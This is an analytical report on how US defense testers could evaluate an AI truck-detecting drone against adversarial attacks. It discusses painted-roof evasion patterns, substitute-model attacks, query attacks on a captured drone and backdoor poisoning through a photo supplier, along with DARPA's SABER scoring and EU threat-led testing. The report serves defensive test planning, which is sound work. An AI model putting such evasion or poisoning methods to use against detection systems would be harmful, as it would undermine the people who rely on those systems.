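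The painted roof can still enter the tests through the mission-based risk assessment, which ranks ways of harming the drone's mission and so determines what testers try. Planners must cover every category of threat relevant to the way the Army will use the drone, and they can work with broad families of threats when intelligence lacks details, but someone has to suggest the roof. The group that does the analysis must include experts in subjects such as cyber effects and "AI-based threats", but a specialist in enemy AI may not know how to fool a detector. The AI manual requires experts in learning models on the larger test team that oversees this group. If none of them attends the risk sessions, the painted roof is left out because the group lacks their expertise.

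The group could also discuss the painted roof and reject it. Someone might cite RAND's Jeep, argue that inflatable decoys are cheaper and more likely, and rank paint tenth on a list whose first six items fill the schedule. That would be reasonable, but the decision should leave a written attack scenario that a later team could reconsider.

Next, the team needs access to the model. DoD makes the program manager responsible for giving testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and wants testers to help write the contract so that they can also see the trained parameters. If the Army signed the drone's contract without providing for this access, the contractor may refuse it or ask for more money. The red team could still train a substitute model and design a pattern against that, which RAND's computer experiment suggests could work nearly as well. A test for poisoning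 would suffer more, because the team needs to see the training photographs to look for orange squares in them.

The red team's pattern then needs approval as a stand-in for the enemy's. Unlike with a jammer, engineers have no enemy version to compare it with. An official who reads the validation rule in Instruction 5000.86 literally could refuse to accredit the painted truck for the operational test.

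*Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on ranges and staff in DOT&E's annual report, suggests a more ordinary way to get the paint onto the range. To imitate enemy air defenses, the operational test office wants enough movable vehicle shells with the right coatings, camouflage and decoys. If the Army had similar shells for trucks, a painted roof could be part of the enemy company's normal equipment. But the office asks for items "typical of those employed by threat operators", so someone would still have to know what those operators typically use.

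If the official accepts the truck, the red team has to carry out the attack, and its members are probably network specialists who have never trained a detector or painted a vehicle. The survivability manual gives teams "freedom of exploration" in cyber tests, within limits set by safety, law and the test plan. It also has them attack from several starting positions, including that of an attacker with neither physical nor logical access to the system. An enemy who can only put things in front of the camera fits that description well. But the team leader could reasonably say that painting a truck isn't a cyber test, and the people who run the opposing company could say that AI isn't their job.

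Testers may run out of time on the range. A fair test needs repeated passes at different heights and in different light, with painted and unpainted trucks. If the Army has the range for ten days and it rains for two of them, the planners will probably cut the paint trials before the jamming trials. They should list the missing trials as a limitation in the test report.

The attack can go unrecorded in the test results even after the trucks have driven past the drone. Since the operator can't see what the model missed, observers need an independent record of where every truck was, known as "ground truth". The operational test office has asked for better tools for collecting it and more consistent collection across ranges, aircraft and weapons. Without this record, the report will show how many of the model's boxes were correct but not how many trucks the model missed.

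Finally, the contractor retrains the model. DoD requires test plans to state how often this happens and what new testing it calls for. If nobody repeats the painted-truck test, the Army has a result for a model that its soldiers no longer use. The new version could perform better or worse against the same pattern.

### A drone that passes every documented attack

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the Army requires the drone to find at least 80 percent of trucks, and that there are 40 practical ways to disguise a truck with paint, netting, mud, branches or scrap metal. The model finds 88 percent of trucks under 28 of these disguises but only 30 percent under the other 12. Nobody on the American side knows this. The threat report documents three disguises, all among the 28 that the model handles well.

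Testers fly 50 passes against each documented disguise, and the drone finds the truck in 132 of the 150 passes, or 88 percent. Allowing for chance, its true rate against these three disguises is probably between 82 and 92 percent, so it passes. Flying more passes would narrow that range, but it would provide no information about the 37 disguises that nobody tried. How well the drone does in a war depends on how the enemy chooses a disguise:

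| Enemy's choice of disguise | Trucks the drone finds |
|---|---|
| One of the three documented disguises | 88% |
| Any of the 40, at random | 71% |
| One that the enemy has learned will work | 30% |

If the testers had instead picked three of the 40 disguises at random, the chance of missing all 12 bad ones would have been 28/40 × 27/39 × 26/38, or about 33 percent. With eight random picks, it would have been about 4 percent. A small amount of unscripted testing would therefore probably have found a weakness this common.

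A rare weakness is much harder to find. If only two of the 40 disguises fool the model, eight random picks would miss both 64 percent of the time. But an enemy who chose at random would rarely pick one of them, and the drone would still find about 85 percent of that enemy's trucks. The rare weakness matters mainly against an enemy who can search for it, for example by experimenting on a captured drone. Intelligence analysts can therefore help testers a great deal by estimating what access the enemy has to the model, even if they have no information about particular disguises.

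The example is exaggerated in one way, because real disguises resemble each other. A model that works against one green net will probably work against another, so results on three disguises are some evidence about the rest, though how much is uncertain. An engineer who has tested a radio against jammers of 15 and 25 watts can estimate the effect of a 20-watt jammer. That kind of estimate is harder for machine-learning systems, because they often show "chaotic changes in response to small input variations", as the Department of Defense's developmental testing office warns.

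The example also overstates the value of testing against documented attacks. The contractor will read the threat report too, and can train the model on the three disguises it describes. A good score on those three is then weaker evidence of robustness than a good score on other disguises.

### What the public test record contains

The operational test office (DOT&E) had 173 systems on its oversight list at the end of September 2025. During the fiscal year, it assessed the survivability of 12 systems and judged six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, mostly because of cyber weaknesses. According to its summary, testers used cyber threats more often than electromagnetic threats or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The summary has no separate category for attacks on AI, so if a team fooled a model during one of these tests, the attack might appear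 under cyber or not at all.

The summary contains no named example of an AI system whose model a red team attacked. The chapters on individual programs or the classified reports behind them may contain one, but the public entries can be hard to interpret. For example, Cloud-Based Command and Control gives air defense commanders a single picture of the sky and "automated decision aids". The Air Force's test agency completed an early operational assessment of it in September 2025, but the public entry doesn't specify whether the decision aids use machine learning or whether anyone tried to mislead them.

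According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), every US combatant command uses the AI-powered Maven Smart System to analyze intelligence and operational data, and it helped the military strike thousands of targets in the early days of the war with Iran. The FY 2025 annual report has no chapter on Maven. The report covers only some systems, so Maven may have been tested anyway, possibly by another organization. But the report doesn't show whether anyone has checked how Maven performs when an enemy feeds it misleading data.

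Some work appears to be under way. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity*, the office's Threat Resource Activity reviewed one program's threat report for machine-learning weaknesses. It also runs boards where intelligence analysts, testers and companies review threats and the models that represent them. The boards for radio-frequency and infrared threats are established, but the AI board was still in its first version in fiscal year 2025. The chapter doesn't specify whether the new board will cover attacks on American AI as well as AI in enemy weapons.

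The office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee titled "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability". The annual report gives only its title and status. The committee's request isn't evidence of a problem, though the committee presumably suspects one.

Outside reviewers have mostly found a shortage of people and equipment. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, cited the office's previous annual report, which said testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. The office expected its new manuals to help but still wanted more resources. In its latest report, it asks for more red team members and for expertise in AI-based cyber attack and defense. This expertise only partly overlaps with what the painted roof requires, since someone can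 be skilled at using AI to break into networks and know little about fooling a camera.

According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO also found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight, including of programs on a faster buying route. The office approved 28 test strategies and master plans and 87 test plans in fiscal year 2025. The Director must approve exceptions to the AI manual, but this safeguard only works if someone on the staff notices that a plan leaves out evasion.

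In 2023, the National Academies committee that studied AI testing for the Air Force wrote that its existing tests, which check a system against its requirements, can reveal an attack if the attack pushes performance below the required level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drone must find 80 of every 100 trucks. It finds 95 unpainted trucks and 82 painted ones. It meets the requirement both times, so the test would not reveal the attack, even though the paint more than tripled the number of trucks the drone missed, from 5 to 18. A backdoor would be even harder to catch. The committee called for red teams to look for such attacks and for the Air Force to test defenses against what they find.

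Slides from the department's Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies similarly call for continuous adversarial testing and red-teaming from development to deployment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which includes the chapter on attacks, endorsed continuous testing with monitoring of systems in use. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, wanted continuous assessment of enemy capabilities as well, beyond the schedule of any one purchase.

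The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency planned to develop some of the missing skills. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, the agency's proposed SABER program would use physical, cyber, electronic and adversarial AI techniques to assess autonomous ground and air vehicles that could deploy within one to three years. The proposal suggests that ordinary red teams could not already do this.

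### Is the validation rule the cause?

The manager has a serious argument that the rule excludes attacks on AI. The AI manual's list is subject to the survivability manual, which relies on intelligence and validated courses of action. Instruction 5000.86 requires validated and accredited threat representations and makes no exception for AI. The operational test office also takes validation seriously, and in fiscal year 2025 it rejected one master plan and one test plan because the programs lacked the resources to validate their computer models.

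Validation is slow even for familiar threats. Analysts have studied anti-ship missiles and their radars for decades, yet according to DOT&E, recent Navy programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated for operational tests. A test team could therefore wait so long for a validated paint pattern that the validation rule would exclude the attack in practice, even if nobody intended that.

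The red team's best reply is that this reading would make the AI manual pointless. DoD requires testers to include evasion and poisoning in live fire tests. The manual's drafters must have known how little intelligence existed on either, so they are unlikely to have written a "must" that almost no program could meet. The red team can add that the live fire paragraph doesn't use the word "validated", that test plans describe validation only "as applicable", and that cyber testers have long used techniques that no intelligence report describes.

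The text supports the red team on live fire and cooperative tests, where the team can present the painted roof as a check for a weakness in the model without claiming that the paint represents any particular enemy. The manager has a better case in the operational test, where the red team plays the enemy and Instruction 5000.86 applies most directly. The rule is therefore most restrictive in the one test that measures the effect on a mission.

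The record gives less support to the manager's side. DOT&E found some of the year's testing inadequate or only partly adequate because of problems such as missing data, unrepresentative test systems, poor computer models and limits on ranges, but it does not cite the lack of a validated threat for AI. It also often approved plans on condition that programs fix survivability testing that omitted some non-kinetic threats, which suggests the office pushes programs to test more kinds of attack.

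This evidence has an obvious bias. The office wrote the testing manuals and depends on Congress for money, so it has more reason to report a staff shortage than a problem with its own rules. A test report also might not show that the rule had excluded an attack. If a planner drops the painted roof in the first meeting because it isn't in the threat report, the final test report need not mention it.

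The rule could also cause some of the other shortages. Programs plan and pay for surrogates, tools and range time years in advance, and they use the threat report to decide what to buy. If painted trucks aren't in the report, nobody budgets for paint, and when the test begins, the trucks are left out for lack of equipment. But in 2016 the office, without citing an intelligence report, asked test agencies to develop attacks on vehicles' internal wiring, so a missing validated threat doesn't always prevent investment.

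Removing any single obstacle would probably change little for the drone. If an intelligence center validated painted roofs, the Army would still need someone to design the pattern, a model to design it against, and enough range days to try it. If the department only dropped the validation rule, the red team would still consist of network specialists. The rule would matter much more for a program that already had a capable team and full access to the model. More programs may be in that position as language models take over much of the coding, which would make validation a more common reason for leaving attacks out.

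The office's report to the Senate committee could clarify this if it explains why past tests omitted attacks on AI. Approved test plans would be better evidence, because each should describe the threats the team will portray and, where applicable, their validation. A reviewer with the right clearance could count how many plans for AI systems include an attack on the model and ask the other programs whether anyone had proposed one.

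## Ways to test attacks that intelligence has not documented

A validated threat gives testers a reason to choose one attack over others and an agreed way to interpret the result. When the drone loses its link to a validated jammer, everyone knows that an enemy has such a jammer. When its model overlooks a truck that the Army's own engineers painted, the result could mean a serious weakness or a clever trick that no enemy will try. A red team that wants to try an undocumented attack therefore has to find another way to justify its choice and establish what the result means. The department's rules already include some ways to do this.

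### Threat families

Department of Defense Manual 5000.99 allows for missing intelligence at the planning stage. If planners lack details of specific enemy systems, their mission-based risk assessment "should consider categories or families of threats". A planner with no report of painted trucks can therefore list a family of threats, such as changing how vehicles look to defeat overhead detection, and rank it beside jamming.

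The planners have to update the assessment at each acquisition decision, so they can replace the family with a specific threat once an intelligence center describes one.

The result depends a lot on how widely the planners define the family. "Adversarial patches" leaves out mud and nets, while "deception" includes so much, such as false radio traffic and forged documents, that nobody could design a test for all of it. A workable definition for the drone would specify the part under attack and the enemy's means, for example anything a truck crew can put on or near a truck that makes the model miss it or mislabel it. Testers could then list the members, from branches to inflatable decoys, and draw some at random. In the invented example of 40 disguises, testing eight chosen at random would probably have revealed a common weakness.

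A program manager could fairly object that a family this wide lets the red team use any attack it likes, including a pattern that takes a laboratory and a month of computing to make. The planners can partly address this by ranking that pattern well below the bucket of mud. A bigger weakness is that the clause covers only the risk assessment. An official could accept the family in the plan and still reject the painted truck in the operational test, where the enemy's courses of action have to be validated.

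An intelligence center could remove that obstacle by validating the family itself. Analysts don't need a report of a particular paint pattern to judge that an army will try to hide its trucks from drones. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) described manipulating what a sensor sees as a modern version of camouflage, which analysts have assessed for decades. The manual also has testers use live data to validate the risk assessment. If the planners rank painted trucks tenth because they expect paint not to work, somebody should check that prediction at least once.

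### Projection from published science

Testers cannot tell from an attack family how good the enemy will be in ten years, the horizon that the acquisition rules set. For forecasts that long, the Defense Science Board recommended starting from physics. It had found that the threat assessments behind a program's requirements are often out of date by the time of testing, years later, and that many complex weapons will stay in service longer than anyone can foresee the threats to them.

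The Board's method separates the parts of an enemy capability that physical laws constrain from the parts that can change quickly. The physical constraints are fairly stable, so a program can base firm requirements on them. An enemy's decision software is much harder to predict, and intelligence agencies can take years to model it in detail. The Board therefore wanted only broad requirements for that software, along with continual assessment of what the enemy is doing. If the enemy advances beyond what the program planned for, the program either formally accepts the risk or plans an upgrade.

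The Board had enemy weapons in mind, but its method also works for paint. Suppose the drone flies at 120 meters with a camera 3,840 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view. The picture covers a strip of ground 2 × 120 × tan 30°, or about 139 meters, wide, so each pixel covers 3.6 centimeters. A truck roof of 2.5 by 6 meters fills about 69 by 166 pixels, or 11,500 pixels. Stripes much narrower than two pixels, or seven centimeters, blur together no matter who designs them. At 1,200 meters the same roof fills only about 115 pixels, so the enemy can do little more than choose its general color.

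An analyst could put these limits in an assessment without any report about the enemy's engineers, and the limits would hold until the Army changed the camera or flew the drone at a different height. Whether 11,500 pixels are enough to fool this particular model depends on its learned parameters, so testers would have to try the attack.

Some of the organization needed for such forecasts already exists. DOT&E lists forecasting threats from scientific advances among the tasks of its Threat Resource Activity, which also takes part in projects to build threat models from intelligence, open sources and industry data. To have more of this work done close to the programs, the Defense Science Board proposed that each executive who oversees a group of related programs pay for a threat assessment team that knows the American systems and works with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Such a team might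 help more with paint attacks than another intelligence report, because only someone who knows the drone's model can judge whether a published method is likely to work on it.

Tests based on published attacks can exaggerate the threat, because researchers publish the attacks that worked, usually under conditions that suited them. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for bids on a program to attack battlefield AI, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency notes that earlier work often assumed full access to the model and complete control over its inputs. The agency treats the published results as an upper bound that attacks may not reach in practice.

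Testers can use the results in the same way. If the drone meets its requirement even against the laboratory version of an attack, they can probably drop that attack from testing. If it fails, they have learned only that a field test is worth paying for. A forecast that assumed the papers' laboratory results would hold in the field would credit the enemy of 2038 with an attack that may never work outdoors.

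### Attackers described by access and effort

Testers can specify what the attacker knows about the model, how often he can query it, what he can alter, and how much time and money he has, instead of naming a country. Security researchers usually call this a threat model, but that term is easily confused with the Defense Intelligence Agency's threat modules, so "attacker model" is safer here.

Cyber testers already do something similar when they attack a system from several starting positions, without having to show that a particular enemy has gained that access. The positions listed in Department of Defense Manual 5000.99 omit an attacker who has the hardware but no login, such as a soldier who picks up a crashed drone, so planners would have to add that position.

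Four attacker models cover most of what an enemy could do to the drone's model:

| Attacker | Knowledge of the model | Queries | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck crew | That the drone looks for vehicles | None | Its own trucks |
| Army with a captured drone | Which pictures get a box | Thousands, through the camera | Its own trucks |
| Army with a stolen copy of the model | Everything | Unlimited | Its own trucks |
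| Army with an agent at a photo supplier | Part of the training data | None | Training photographs and its own trucks |

Recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the NIST taxonomy. If engineers take 30 seconds to hold a picture in front of a captured drone and record the result, 1,000 queries take a little over eight hours. Working through the camera probably takes more queries. If it takes ten times as many, the work takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The truck crew and the army with a captured drone may therefore be separated by only two weeks of work, provided the drone still runs and the engineers can see its detection boxes.

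In RAND's computer experiments, the attacker who knew least still did about 85 percent as much damage as the one who knew everything. This suggests that the Army would gain little by assuming an enemy who knows little.

In RAND's outdoor test, by contrast, distance protected the models even from a team that knew everything about them. Neither result gives a figure for this drone, because its camera, model and usual height are all different.

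The table also suggests an order for the tests. An army with a stolen copy of the model can do everything that a truck crew can do. If the model withstands a red team with the full copy, testers have little reason to run flight tests of the weaker attacks. If the truck crew's mud and nets defeat it, the Army knows it has a problem before anyone computes an adversarial pattern. The agent at the supplier doesn't fit this order. He may know less than the army with the stolen copy, but he can plant a backdoor, so poisoning needs its own test.

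This ordering helps answer a serious objection to testing without a validated list, that it never ends. AI testing is hard to limit even when there is no enemy to consider. In its guidebook on developmental testing of AI, the Department of Defense calls comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

Suppose the testers want four heights, three kinds of light and ten passes for each combination, which makes 120 passes for each kind of truck. Testing four attackers, plus an unaltered truck for comparison, would take 600 passes, or 100 hours at ten minutes each. If the testers fly only the truck crew, the army with the stolen copy and the unaltered truck, they need 360 passes, or 60 hours, which fits into eight dry days of eight hours on the range. The poisoning test would have to happen elsewhere, mostly on a computer.

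The attacker's budget also determines when the team stops. If the attacker model allows two weeks and $5,000 to design a pattern, the team stops after two weeks. The test agency can then report that a team with a captured drone, two weeks and $5,000 got trucks past the drone in, say, 40 percent of passes, which is true whether or not any army ever tries the attack.

A red-team test is only as good as the red team. If an inexperienced team fails with a stolen copy of the model, the testers may wrongly conclude that weaker attackers would fail too. Somebody also has to set the budget, and the program manager will want a smaller one than the red team does. Intelligence analysts can help set it, even without any report about paint, by estimating whether the enemy will capture a working drone. For a small drone that infantry companies fly near the front, they would probably say yes.

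### Public catalogues, and whether publication is enough

MITRE's ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI, could serve as a threat library until the intelligence centers write their own modules. The drone's analyst would strike out techniques that could not be used against the drone, such as attacks on chatbots. For the rest, the analyst would record whether MITRE's cases are real incidents or demonstrations, since most of the recent ones are demonstrations. The planning group would adopt the remaining entries for a fixed period and ask an intelligence center to assess them in the meantime.

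A common library of provisional threats would preserve some of the comparability that validation gives. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the department give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools, possibly including models of adversarial threats, so that programs don't each build their own. The Threat Resource Activity already keeps a database of validated threat models for the test ranges. The provisional library should probably stay separate from that database, or people would soon mistake provisional threats for validated ones.

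The catalogue would offer little that is relevant to the drone, because most of its cases concern commercial products. A manager would often be right to question what a fraud against an identity-check website has to do with trucks.

The red team can argue more broadly that it doesn't need proof that an enemy has an openly published attack before testing it. Such proof matters for a missile because missiles are hard to build, but anyone who can read a paper and run its code already has most of what the paper's attack requires.

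The Department of Defense accepts this reasoning for ordinary software. Its Manual 5000.99 requires cyber testers' tools to look at least for the weaknesses in the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. Testers then assess whether an attacker could exploit them. The rule applies regardless of which foreign service has used a flaw.

The comparison is imperfect because a listed flaw is normally present in every copy of the affected version, while a pattern that fools a research model may not fool the drone's. The enemy would have to develop the pattern again using a substitute model, then make it work at a distance, in dust and in changing light. Publication therefore proves that the enemy has what it needs to start developing an attack, but not that it has one that works.

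Publication of an attack is a good reason to test it. The main uncertainty is whether the attack works on the drone being tested, and a report that an enemy laboratory had read the paper would not resolve that. But publication is a poor reason to predict that the enemy will use the attack, and the red team shouldn't claim otherwise. The same argument for testing applies to thousands of papers, so testers still need to consider how much access and effort each attack would require when deciding which ones to try.

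### Free exploration with labeled findings

Cyber red teams already have some freedom to follow any openings they find. A test agency could extend that freedom to the drone's model and label each finding by the strength of the evidence about the enemy. "Validated" would mean an approved intelligence description covers the attack. "Plausible" would mean the team used only access and resources that the enemy could reasonably get. "Worst-case" would mean the team had help that nobody has reason to think the enemy has.

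With invented results, the report on the drone might look like this:

| Finding | Label | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A truck-mounted jammer cuts the link at 900 meters | Validated | The jammer is in the threat report |
| Mud and netting cut the share of trucks found from 88 to 60 percent | Plausible | Any truck crew could do it |
| A pattern designed on a captured drone hides trucks when the drone flies below 50 meters | Plausible | Analysts expect the enemy to capture drones |
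| A pattern designed with the model's parameters hides trucks at every height tested | Worst-case | No evidence that the enemy has the parameters |

The survivability manual contains no such labels, but cyber teams already log much of the information needed for them, such as the time, tools and privileges each attack required. A team that designs paint patterns could keep the same kind of log.

Before test flights begin, the agency should decide which kinds of attacker access to label plausible and which to label worst-case. Otherwise, after a bad result, the program manager will argue that the attack was worst-case and the red team will argue that it was plausible. Neither should make the final decision. The test agency could make it, with advice from the intelligence representative on the planning team.

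Labels also keep findings useful when the intelligence changes. If analysts learn next year that someone has stolen the model, the agency can relabel the last finding in the table from worst-case to plausible without repeating the flight test, as long as the contractor hasn't retrained the model since the test.

Decision makers may discount everything that isn't labeled "validated". An official who reads only the summary could take "worst-case" to mean "won't happen". A newspaper could make the opposite mistake by reporting that the drone fails against painted trucks and leaving out how the team designed the paint.

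The agency can reduce both risks by reporting an attack's effect on the mission (such as how many trucks reached the river unseen) separately from the evidence that an enemy could cause that effect. Intelligence analysts separate likelihood from confidence for a similar reason. But this reporting does not ensure that anyone acts on the findings, and the survivability manual does not require a program to fix a weakness that is merely plausible.

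### How the European Union tests banks

European regulators specify how much of a test may be based on an imagined attacker. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on the computer security of financial firms, requires selected banks, exchanges, insurers and other firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which hired attackers imitate real criminals or hostile states. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), now in force, sets the technical standard for these tests.

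The bank first hires a threat intelligence provider, whose staff must be separate from the attackers. The provider typically spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely enemies, then proposes scenarios that differ in who attacks and how. The person who runs the test inside the bank chooses at least three scenarios after hearing from the provider, the attackers and the public authority's test managers.

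In a European bank test, no more than one of the chosen scenarios may be "non-threat-led". That scenario may use a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat", which must have high predictive value, or something similar, given how the regulators expect the threats to the bank to develop.

The authority must then approve the intelligence report and the attack plan. The attackers work in secret on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Once the authority has accepted the test reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a remediation plan that covers every finding and its root cause. The Commission makes no exception for findings from the fictional scenario.

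Under a similar rule, the drone's test might include a jammer and an intrusion into the ground station, with painted trucks as the forward-looking scenario. The limit would protect the program manager from a test dominated by speculative threats, and the red team could still officially include an attack that no report describes. A provider's four-week study would also be much shorter than the three months the Defense Intelligence Agency needed for its pilot VOLT report.

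The European rule has gaps that the Army would need to fill. The fictional scenario is optional and someone who works for the bank chooses the scenarios, so a cautious bank can pick three familiar attacks. Criminals also attack banks constantly, so intelligence providers have far more evidence about those attacks than anyone has about attacks on detection models.

The consequences differ too, because a bank that does badly repairs its systems and carries on, whereas a weapon that does badly in an operational test can lose its funding. The limit also restricts only the number of scenarios, not how much each one counts toward the verdict. If the drone failed only the painted-truck scenario, an imagined attack would still decide the result. The Army could avoid this by reporting that scenario separately from the drone's score against its requirements.

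### SABER

DARPA is trying out several of these ideas on real vehicles. On its *SABER* program page, the agency says that nobody has "practically demonstrated" the attacks from the research literature in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield AI are "largely unknown". The program manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said in a 2025 DARPA announcement that no well-developed capability existed to assess fielded AI systems. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that people had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training process.

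Contractors build the attack tools, and a government team uses them against vehicles from other programs. In the first exercise, the team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones.

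The attackers get no passwords, model parameters or ready-made backdoors in advance, so they have to obtain access as an enemy would. However, DARPA told bidders in April 2025 that the tool builders would get details of the vehicles from the start of the program. The attack has to go through the AI, so the attackers may steal the model's parameters to design a better pattern but may not take over a vehicle's steering directly.

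DARPA scores the red team with a formula that combines the damage an attack does with its time and cost:

Score = 1 / (*w*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *w*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower *P* means more damage. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to run from zero to one, and the *w*'s are weights that reflect the military situation. A higher score means a better attack. With invented values for two attacks on the drone, and weights that add up to one, the ranking depends entirely on the weights:

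| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Computed pattern | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Counting time and cost discourages inflated threats, because even a highly effective attack scores badly if it takes a year and a laboratory. But it also makes the score hard to interpret on its own. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above the baseline by the end of each exercise. Contractors could achieve that without doing any more damage, by making the same attack faster and cheaper until the sum in the denominator falls by about 29 percent. A test agency would need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

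The program is still under way. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the government's award notice, records a February 1, 2026 contract with the defense company BAE Systems. The contract is worth $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

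DARPA planned a 24-month program, with the ground vehicle exercise in months 5 to 13 and the drone exercise in months 14 to 22. The drone exercise would begin in March 2027 if the program started with the February award, or in June 2027 if it started in May. DARPA doesn't seem to have published any results yet. It expected some of the work to be classified as secret, so the most useful numbers may never become public.

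Even without public results, SABER could change how the department tests. Bastian named the operational test office among the program's partners, and the government team has to write up its methods for others to use. A red team would have a much stronger case that its own attack is plausible if it could show how DARPA's team had attacked a similar drone, at a known cost and with known access.

### Paying for fixes, and testing again

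Once a test finds a weakness, the program comes under pressure to fix it and might spend money on stopping an attack that no enemy will ever use. This risk is probably the best practical argument for validation, which at least ties spending to enemies that exist.

The Army can estimate how likely the attack would have to be to justify the cost of a fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix costs $2 million and that without it, the attack would force the Army to spend $20 million on extra drones and flights to find the same number of trucks. The fix is worth its cost if the chance of the enemy using the attack is above 10 percent. Under the intelligence community's standards, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, so even an attack that analysts call unlikely could justify this fix. If the fix cost $15 million, the threshold would be 75 percent, and the Army might reasonably leave the weakness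 alone.

Some fixes take little effort, such as the retraining that almost cancelled the effect of RAND's radar reflectors. But a fix that stops one pattern may work only until the enemy designs another. If that takes two weeks with a captured drone, the fix protects the Army for only two weeks. Training operators not to assume a road is empty because the screen shows no boxes might do more good, and it would work against disguises that nobody has thought of yet.

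The Defense Science Board's other main proposal, continuous testing, would make these decisions less final. The Board wanted testing to begin before a program formally starts and continue after soldiers have the system, with data from training and operations going into a shared repository. For systems that contain machine learning, it called for constant monitoring, because the data a model receives in the field can differ from the data it was trained on.

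The Board matched testing to how often a system changes. A model that recognizes major combat vehicles may need only occasional updates, and testers can check each one themselves. A system for defeating roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours because the enemy keeps adapting, so the Board recommended automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results. The drone would need only occasional updates at first, but could need rapid ones as soon as the enemy notices what it misses.

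Automation would make it cheaper to keep testing undocumented attacks. After the range test, the Army could save its photographs of every disguise and run them through each new version of the model before sending it to the infantry. This check could catch an update that made the drone worse at finding trucks under netting, and the Army could add pictures whenever soldiers came across a truck that the drone had missed. The check can't replace flight tests, and it covers only disguises that someone has already tried.
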